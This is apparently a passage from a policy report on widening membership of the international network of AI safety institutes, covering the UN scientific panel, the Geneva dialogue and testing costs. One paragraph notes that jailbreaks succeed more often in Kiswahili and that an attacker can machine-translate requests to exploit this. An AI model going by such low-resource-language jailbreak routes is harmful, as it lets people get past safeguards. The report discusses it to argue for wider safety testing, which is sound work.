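The 40 experts come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The table counts them by region and uses the World Bank income groups in effect when they were appointed. It puts Turkey in Asia and Russia in Europe.

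| Region | Panel experts | Of these, from high-income countries | Network members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Europe | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| North America | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **23** | **10** |

Seventeen of the 40 experts (42.5 per cent) come from countries that are not high-income, compared with one of the Network's ten members.

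The share of experts from the Global Majority depends on which rich or powerful Asian countries are counted. Without Australia, Israel and Japan, the regions in Okolo and Raji's definition account for 22 experts (55 per cent). Also excluding Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates lowers the number to 18 (45 per cent). The Network would have three Global Majority members under the wider count (Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) and only Kenya under the narrower one.

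Rich countries are still over-represented on the panel. Eighteen of the experts come from countries that the Network covers, counting all 27 EU members. These countries have 14 per cent of the world's people and 45 per cent of the seats. India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, have three seats between them, and Kenya has no seat.

Counting seats also overstates how much influence governments have over the panel. The experts serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so Pakistan, for example, cannot tell its citizen on the panel what to write.

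### What the panel may and may not do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) assigns the panel to work on "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel must write one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. The experts present the report at the dialogue and, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, update the Assembly up to twice a year.

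The panel has no mandate to run its own tests, and a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a company to hand over a model. The panel must also stay out of military matters. It can discuss a model's ability to find security holes in civilian software, but it considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate when the misuse concerns the military.

The panel has modest resources. Its experts wrote their first report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Although the panel is open to the whole world, it relies on a few wealthy donors, namely Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. All three countries belong to the network of AI safety institutes, directly or through the EU.

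### What the panel found about low-resource settings

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text for training than in English. More than 7,000 languages are in use. The panel estimates that over 1,000 of them already have the data and other foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems, but developers do not yet serve them.

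The panel's evidence on safety comes from studies from 2024 and 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. The Network's own language exercise had more mixed results, with Kiswahili fairly close to English overall but much weaker against jailbreaks. The panel's finding is probably right about deliberate attacks but less certain for ordinary requests.

Its most alarming example concerns Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. The panel doesn't report how often such errors happen.

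Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse, such as the panel's example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. Kenya's ten fraud tasks for the Network's agent exercise were an attempt to test for such misuse, and the Network could easily commission more.

The panel considers countries in the Global South more exposed because they rely on foreign software, have less capacity to recover from harm, and lack the local data that would make systems work well. But it found that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

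The report repeats a UN trade body's 2025 finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The number would be lower now if attending the New Delhi summit or the Geneva dialogue counted as taking part.

The panel wants evaluators to test the whole system people use, including its tools and surroundings, not only the model. This supports Orembo's point that a model can pass its safety tests and still do harm once an institution uses it. In one of the panel's more hopeful cases, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because clinics were already in place to treat them.

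As remedies, the panel suggests building national and regional AI safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators. It calls several existing venues for dialogue, including the Network, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and considers a UN platform a promising option for more continuous talks. One might expect a UN panel to favor a UN platform, but "ad hoc" fairly describes how the Network admits members and invites guests.

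### The Geneva dialogue

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, about 84 per cent of the UN's membership, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

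The safety session, on the second morning, lasted just under three hours. Giving each of the 163 delegations three minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, records ten governments speaking from the floor, five of them from countries that are not high-income. The session was about making different countries' rules compatible, so speakers spent little time on what safety means.

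Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, argued that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks evaluators measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they cover. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said. She proposed that before the 2027 dialogue governments agree on basics such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and methods for testing in many languages. Later, they could start to recognise one another's test results.

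Pakistan came closest to criticising the Network directly. Its delegate complained that a few states and firms were setting the standards through national safety institutes in which "most of the world has no voice". He wanted countries to develop safety norms at the UN, as equals. He also argued that a country cannot trust a system it has no means of assessing, and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise.

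South Africa accepted that existing frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, had set a useful baseline. But it warned that governance could reinforce inequality, and that countries pursuing digital sovereignty might adopt incompatible rules. According to Orembo, it also demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

Pakistan's two requests call for different solutions. The UN can give every government an equal say in writing a norm, but pooling expertise requires people and money, and the dialogue has none to distribute.

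Richer countries had some of the same complaints. Latvia, which the Network covers through the EU, pointed out that its language has only about two million speakers and costs several times more to process than more widely spoken languages. Membership has not solved this problem for Latvia and may not solve it for other countries.

Britain's minister, Seema Malhotra, told the session that her country was chairing the Network. She offered developing countries help with AI tools in more than 40 African languages and support for 13 laboratories, but said nothing about admitting new members.

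Even a meeting open to all states can be hard to attend. A speaker from the AI centre at IIT Madras said he was standing in for a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get a visa at short notice.

The dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, but no binding commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's benefits and risks, gaps in capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Governments can agree on all four without deciding who tests AI models. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

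### What governments said in September 2026

World leaders discussed AI again at the General Assembly in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China.

Several states wanted a say in common rules. Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI, and the prime minister of Barbados said every state should have the chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect them all. South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in those rules and linked this to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines much of the world's cobalt, made a similar link and backed a fund to build AI capacity.

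Others worried more about too much control. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. Countries outside the Network don't share one position on AI safety, so no single new member could speak for them all.

Pakistan took a middle position. At a Security Council briefing on 23 September, its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

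The fear is reasonable, since the US government had briefly kept foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models that June. A slowdown would also keep today's leaders ahead if they could keep using their strongest models while others waited. But it could help countries like Pakistan by giving them time to train evaluators before the next models come out. Which effect would be larger depends on who sets the pace and whether other countries keep access to the models already on sale.

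Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported it. They also wanted to explore a new international institution, which might combine broad membership with real testing, though the idea is still early. In the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no one asks for a seat in the Network.

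### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* falls between the UN's approach and the Network's. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley Park summit, and Britain provides its secretariat. More than 100 independent experts wrote the February 2026 edition, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report's advisory panel has nominees from the EU, the OECD and more than 30 countries, including China and India.

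China and India, which are outside the Network, therefore have a role in reviewing the science of frontier AI alongside most of its members. Reviewing published research is easier to share than testing, because it requires no access to secret models and reveals little that could help an attacker.

The report's lead writer told the Geneva session that the two reviews complement each other. The UN panel looks at AI broadly, while the *International AI Safety Report* focuses on severe risks from general-purpose models. But the two are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the older report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel also cites the older report several times, including for its argument that governments must often act before they have good evidence. When the two agree, it may be partly because they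 rely on the same work.

### What a seat gives a government

| Body | Vote | Voice | Evidence | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | No published voting rules; usually consensus | Meetings and joint tests | Whatever members choose to share | Only through joint tests or a member's own agreements |
| UN General Assembly | One per state | Speeches and resolutions | The panel's public reports | None |
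| UN dialogue | None | Open to every state, with little time each | The panel's public reports | None |
| UN panel | None for governments | Comments when the panel updates the Assembly | Public reports | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | None | A nominee on the advisory panel | Published report | None |

In the General Assembly, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel over American objections, which could not have happened in a group that works by consensus. But a vote doesn't give the UN access to models for testing. American institutions built 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations report. An evaluator that wants to examine such models before their release depends mostly on American companies, and the US government opposes giving the UN authority over AI.

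Wide membership has not made the UN panel slow. Its 40 experts finished their report in about three months, while the Network's ten members took seven months after their consensus in San Diego to produce their first guidance. The comparison slightly favors the UN, because independent experts can agree on a text without asking their governments, and the panel did not require every expert to endorse every point.

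The UN could supply some of what the Network lacks. The panel has experts from eight African countries and four in Latin America and the Caribbean, who could identify languages and harms that the Network has never tested. The dialogue lets governments without an institute explain what they want to know. But neither could replace the Network's laboratories unless the Assembly gave them a new mandate and somebody paid for staff and computers. Developers would probably be reluctant to share dangerous results with a body that answers to 193 states.

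The Network could supply the evidence that the UN panel needs. The panel reviews existing research, so it can report a failure in Tigrinya or Hausa only after somebody has measured it. If neither the Network nor any university tests a language, the panel will have little to say about it, however many African experts it has. This is why Costa Rica's complaint matters in practice, and a panel that only reviews research cannot fix the problem.

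The panel and the Network already have some links. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the UN panel, works at CSIRO, the national science agency, which helped Australia with the Network's tests. In Geneva she praised the multilingual exercise as a good model of cooperation. Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the session, suggested connecting the panel's work with the Network's. No formal arrangement appears to exist, but a simple one would need few resources. The panel could publish a yearly list of untested languages and harms, and the Network's members could choose some to test and publish the results in time for the next dialogue.

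## Should more countries be admitted? The arguments on each side

If the Network's members tested languages that the UN panel had listed, countries outside it would get useful results without joining. Whether those countries should also be able to join is harder to settle, although hardly anyone argues for keeping the group at ten. Even CSIS, which worried a good deal about the Network's size, wanted it open to countries that could contribute. The disagreement is mostly about which countries to admit, on what terms, and whether membership is worth having.

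### Used everywhere, tested in a few languages

One argument for admitting more countries is that some could test models in additional languages. Companies sell the same models almost everywhere, and safeguards that work in one language can fail in another. The Network's two later joint tests covered eleven of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In 2024, CSIS similarly suggested that developing countries might notice risks that the members and their companies had missed.

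The network's members can run tests in a language without admitting the country where people speak it. They tested Telugu and Hindi without India, though the automated judges were unreliable in both. Adan and colleagues (2026) point out that the people best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring tools, but accept that they can't tell from the records whether this lack of control caused the failures.

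The judges were also unreliable in Kiswahili, even though Kenya was already a member. Letting fluent speakers decide how to score the answers would probably help most. Membership could give them that power, but Kenya's membership hasn't done so yet.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Orembo bases her case on deployment risks, which depend on how an institution uses a system as well as on what the model can do. For example, a model that uses pay records to decide who gets a loan may work tolerably well in a country where most workers have payslips and can complain to a regulator. The same model could turn down many people who would have repaid in a country where most work is informal, and they may have nobody to complain to. A laboratory test of the model would give the same result in both countries.

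Orembo thinks much safety policy assumes a country where courts, journalists and a data protection authority can act on a transparency report, for example. Such a report is much less useful in countries where they can't. She concludes that countries need to produce their own evidence about imported systems.

The Network is probably not the right place for this work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, object that the institutes study frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of such systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone are known to have at least 234 algorithms. In one unnamed Latin American country, auditors found that a system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks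 was in practice detecting poverty, a flaw that joint tests of language models would not have caught.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the development banks and charities that pay for much of this AI to require independent audits. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit if funders took the advice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also understate the scope of the institutes' work. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the Network's members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, though they had not settled how.

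Deployment risks are a strong reason to test AI in more places, but probably a weaker reason to do so through the Network, because a development bank could already demand an audit without any country joining.

### A say in the rules

Okolo and Raji argue from fairness. They say a few countries design AI standards that other countries end up living with, and that people who have to live with rules should help write them. They say inclusion must mean more than attending on the sidelines or signing texts that others have drafted. The work they cite in support includes *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), which Okolo co-wrote with Adan and others, so the two are not independent sources.

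The Network's guidance is voluntary, but standards can impose costs without being law. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that developed countries, by setting standards first, make it more expensive for latecomers to comply and take part. A developer that has passed a test ten governments accept has little reason to pay for a different one in an eleventh country. It would have even less reason if members recognised one another's evaluations, as *Safer together* suggested, because a pass in one country would then count in all ten.

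But a country that helps to write an agreement may still not sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, yet Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework* also cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five main international declarations on AI safety. Some of the others may not have been invited to sign, and some may not have wanted to. Fairness is a good reason to invite more countries, but many of them might decline.

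Members also have a self-interested reason to consider admitting more countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that if the AI summits relied heavily on the Network, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and participate less, which would weaken the summits' legitimacy. Any agreement that uses the Network's methods could lose legitimacy in the same way.

### Weak points for attackers

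Wider membership might also make the current members safer. Attacks that use AI can cross borders, and a government that can't test models will be slower to notice that a safeguard has failed. Adan and colleagues (2024) list autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the dangers that no country is immune to. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that developers might move to countries with the weakest standards.

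The worry that developers will relocate seems overstated for most countries. A frontier developer needs huge data centres and many specialists, and it would gain little by leaving because testing is voluntary in most member countries. The worry makes more sense for the United Arab Emirates, which has money and its own AI industry.

An AI testing unit in Ghana would not do much to stop Ghanaian criminals, because they can use the same models as criminals elsewhere. Banks and the police would probably do more.

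The argument is much stronger for languages. In the joint tests, jailbreaks worked unusually well in Kiswahili. An attacker in London who doesn't speak it can use software to translate a request and translate the answer back. Any weakness Kenyan testers find is therefore a weakness for Britain too, so rich members have good reason to pay for tests in languages that few of their own citizens speak.

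### Would a bigger Network be slower?

The main argument for keeping the network small is CSIS's argument about speed and expertise. In 2024, Adan and colleagues similarly feared that a larger group might settle for the little that every member could accept.

If every member has a veto, adding members makes agreement less likely. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to any given text, independently of the others. Ten members would all agree 82 per cent of the time, but thirty would all agree only 55 per cent. Members could avoid much of this problem by voting, or by letting a few institutes do a piece of work and the rest opt in. Two or three institutes have led each joint test, and a Network of thirty could work the same way.

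New members might also have different priorities. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance initiatives. Initiatives that choose members by shared values tend to emphasise rights and safety, while those open to everyone put more weight on sovereignty and development. This comparison can't show that open membership causes the difference, because founders usually choose the agenda and the members together. The Network has already dropped "safety" from its name without admitting any new members.

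### Sharing secrets with more partners

Every extra partner is another place from which information can leak. Thurnherr suggests that the British and American institutes share information with the Network unless it is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, or could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. Under this proposal, they might still give withheld information to a trusted ally, and they would decide unclear cases one at a time.

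| Thurnherr's tier | Examples | Share with the Network? |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Yes, by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, test results after a model's release | Case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | No |

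This scheme weakens the case for a small membership. The institutes would keep the most sensitive material from all other members, so a new member would not see it either. Much of the least sensitive material, such as Inspect and the best-practice guidance, is already public.

The problem is the material in between, especially detailed methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. A country with poor cybersecurity could leak these methods if it joined. The existing members could still admit it and withhold the methods until it had secured its systems.

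AI companies may be harder to satisfy. Adan and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers work with the British and American governments largely because they are based in those countries and feel some pressure to cooperate. The Network as a whole can't apply that pressure, which is one reason Adan and colleagues advised against trying to give all its members early access to models.

Thurnherr also mentions a risk of sharing too much. If all the institutes use the same methods, they may all make the same mistakes. New members that ran their own tests would offer some protection against that.

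### Few developers and few experts

Thurnherr singles out Britain and the United States because frontier AI companies operate there, which gives their institutes more direct access to information. This could support limiting the Network to countries that have such companies.

But a Network chosen this way would include China, and there would be little reason to keep Australia or Kenya. The argument also matters mainly before a model's release, since anyone with enough computing power can test a model once its weights are public. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* discusses the suggestion that openly shared models give Global Majority countries a practical way to take part in safety work.

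A more serious doubt is whether poorer countries would be wise to join. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) asks why African governments largely overlook AI safety, and finds that a shortage of resources is a natural explanation. Governments with urgent problems in health, education and energy may reasonably put AI safety second. If a country has only thirty people who could test a frontier model, some of them might do more good building software for its hospitals.

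The paper responds that waiting is risky because once a government has come to see AI mainly as a route to development, safety can look like an obstacle. A government that waits for complaints may also overlook harms that have no identifiable victims to create political pressure.

The experts may also have more time than the argument assumes. In 2026 Adan and colleagues cited a UN Development Programme estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. A testing unit with its own computers could give some of the other 95 per cent more to do. Nobody should press a government to join if it has better uses for its engineers, but that concern is no reason to turn away one that applies, since each government can judge its own priorities.

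### A seat without computers or models

A third view is that membership alone changes little. Adan and colleagues argued in 2026 that a country can take part in evaluations without having any control over them. They call this a "control gap" and think more resources would not close it if the terms stayed the same. Kenya's part in the joint tests fits their description, so admitting more countries on the same terms would give them the same limited role.

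They propose conditions that anyone can check against the public record. The table applies them to Kenya's part in the agent exercise.

| Condition | Did Kenya have it? |
|---|---|
| Leads at least one kind of harm or set of tasks, including the scoring | Partly. It wrote fraud tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Gets models and computing power directly | No. The lead institute ran the tests |
| Has written terms of access that last several years | No published terms |
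| Tests local risks, with automated judges checked in its own language | Partly. The tasks were local, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
| Can publish separately and keep using the tests | Partly. It got credit as an author but has no documented right to reuse them |

This would be an argument against admission only if the terms could not improve. They have improved a little, with Kenya moving from grading answers to writing tasks. The terms also matter to richer members such as Canada. The evidence supports better terms more than a smaller Network, and these conditions would be reasonable ones to offer the next country that joins.

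They also suggest that an applicant should ask for direct access to models. A government with three testers could easily use up all their time grading answers for other people's tests. If the members offered it that work without such access, the government would do better to decline and test open-weight models at home.

Adan and colleagues also doubt that short projects can build lasting capacity. They think a country needs its own computers, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. They say Kenya has the team and the mandate, although no public record shows who employs the team or what law supports it.

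### What a small team would cost

CSIS's figures of about $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff work out to roughly $400,000 per person, including the institutes' non-salary spending. At that rate, a team of six would cost $2.4 million a year. A lower-middle-income country could probably run one for much less, because salaries are lower.

Suppose a government hires six people to test eight models a year in three languages. Four of the models have public weights, and the team pays developers for access to the other four, which are closed. The team repeats the Network's 699 language prompts and 156 agent tasks and adds 40 hacking puzzles. The prices in the table are round-number assumptions, not quotes from employers or cloud companies.

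| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six staff | $50,000 each, about twenty times Kenya's GDP per person | $300,000 |
| Office, equipment and security | A quarter of the cost of staff | $75,000 |
| Use of closed models | 4.2 billion tokens at $10 per million | $42,000 |
| Rented computers for open-weight models | Eight high-end chips for 1,000 hours, at $3 per chip per hour | $24,000 |
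| People to check the answers | 2,400 hours at $10 | $24,000 |
| Travel to meetings | Four trips at $4,000 | $16,000 |
| **Total** | | **$481,000** |

The hours for checking are based on the assumption that two people read each result, taking two minutes for a chatbot's answer and ten for an agent's record. The token count is based on an assumed 1,000 tokens for each language prompt, 100,000 for each agent task, and 2.5 million for each attempt at a hacking puzzle, with ten attempts per puzzle.

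Hacking tests account for nearly all the spending on closed models. They use a billion tokens per model, which costs $10,000. Running the language prompts on the same model costs about $20, plus $1,400 for people to check the answers. A poor country can therefore easily afford to test models in its own languages, and could afford a modest number of hacking tests.

Salaries are the least certain item. If the government had to pay each tester $150,000 a year to stop them from leaving for foreign companies, the annual total would rise to about $1.2 million. If tokens cost ten times as much, it would be about $860,000. Both totals are far below the typical institute's budget. Five years at the original estimate would cost $2.4 million, or 0.2 per cent of the cost of Kenya's AI strategy.

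Training a frontier model costs far more. Brookings cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, enough to fund this team for about two thousand years.

The money would not buy access to unreleased models, and the estimate leaves out the cost of building new cyber ranges, testing for biological risks and auditing systems inside hospitals or ministries. A team of six would also lose a third of its staff if two people resigned.

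### Six ways to include more countries

| Option | Who would pay | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | The new member, for its staff and travel | A say in guidance and a place in joint tests | Too few computers and no early access to models |
| Observer status | The observer, mainly for travel | Contacts and early knowledge of the members' plans | No vote and no right to test |
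| Tiers of information sharing | Existing members, in staff time | Much of the worry about leaks | Little new testing capacity |
| Paid secondments | The host institute or a donor | A shortage of skills | No laboratory at home, and staff may not return |
| A shared testing platform | Members through fees, or a donor | A shortage of computing power | Dependence on whoever runs it, and no early access unless developers agree |
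| Rotating leadership | Each host in turn, with help for poorer ones | Control of the agenda by the same few members | No seat for outsiders |

Most of these options would work better in combination. A secondment to London, for example, would cost about a fifth as much as the six-person team if pay and housing came to $100,000 a year. But Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and a tester who spends a year in London may well stay. The tester is more likely to return if a job and computers are waiting at home.

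Much of the software for a shared platform already exists, including Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Members would still need to add computing time, accounts for using closed models, and a rule that lets each country choose its own tests.

The joint funding that Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024 need not be expensive. A fund of $2 million a year would pay for about four teams of six. If the ten members split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000. If they split it in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States would pay about $920,000 and Kenya about $4,000.

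If bigger contributors had more say, as CSIS wanted, Kenya would have very little. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) suggests separating votes from fees to give developing countries more representation. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member one vote however much it pays. That seems a better model for the Network, because a poorer member's main contribution may be finding a failure that nobody else would have found.

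Curl also wants members' required fees to cover the core work, because donors can withdraw voluntary money. More than three quarters of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and critics say this makes it too eager to please donors. Fees also need some flexibility, as when CERN suspended Greece's payments during its debt crisis and let it remain a member.

Okolo and Raji want leadership to rotate, as it does in the G7 and G20. *Safer together* warns that priorities may shift with each new host and that the organisation may lose knowledge it has built up. As a compromise, Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024 a secretariat with permanent staff, probably from Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating members. If there were one rotating place and it changed every year, each of the other eight members would wait eight years between turns. With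 three places, the wait would be under three years.

Members who are unsure about admitting a country could first work with it on a single project. Adan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that any problems with such an arrangement end when the project does. The members could, for instance, ask Nigeria to lead a test in Hausa and Yoruba, with direct access to the models and control over the scoring. If the work was good, Nigeria could apply for full membership.

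For that, the Network would need to publish conditions for joining. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends criteria for taking part in one track of the summits, with regular reviews, and the Network could adopt a similar system at almost no cost.
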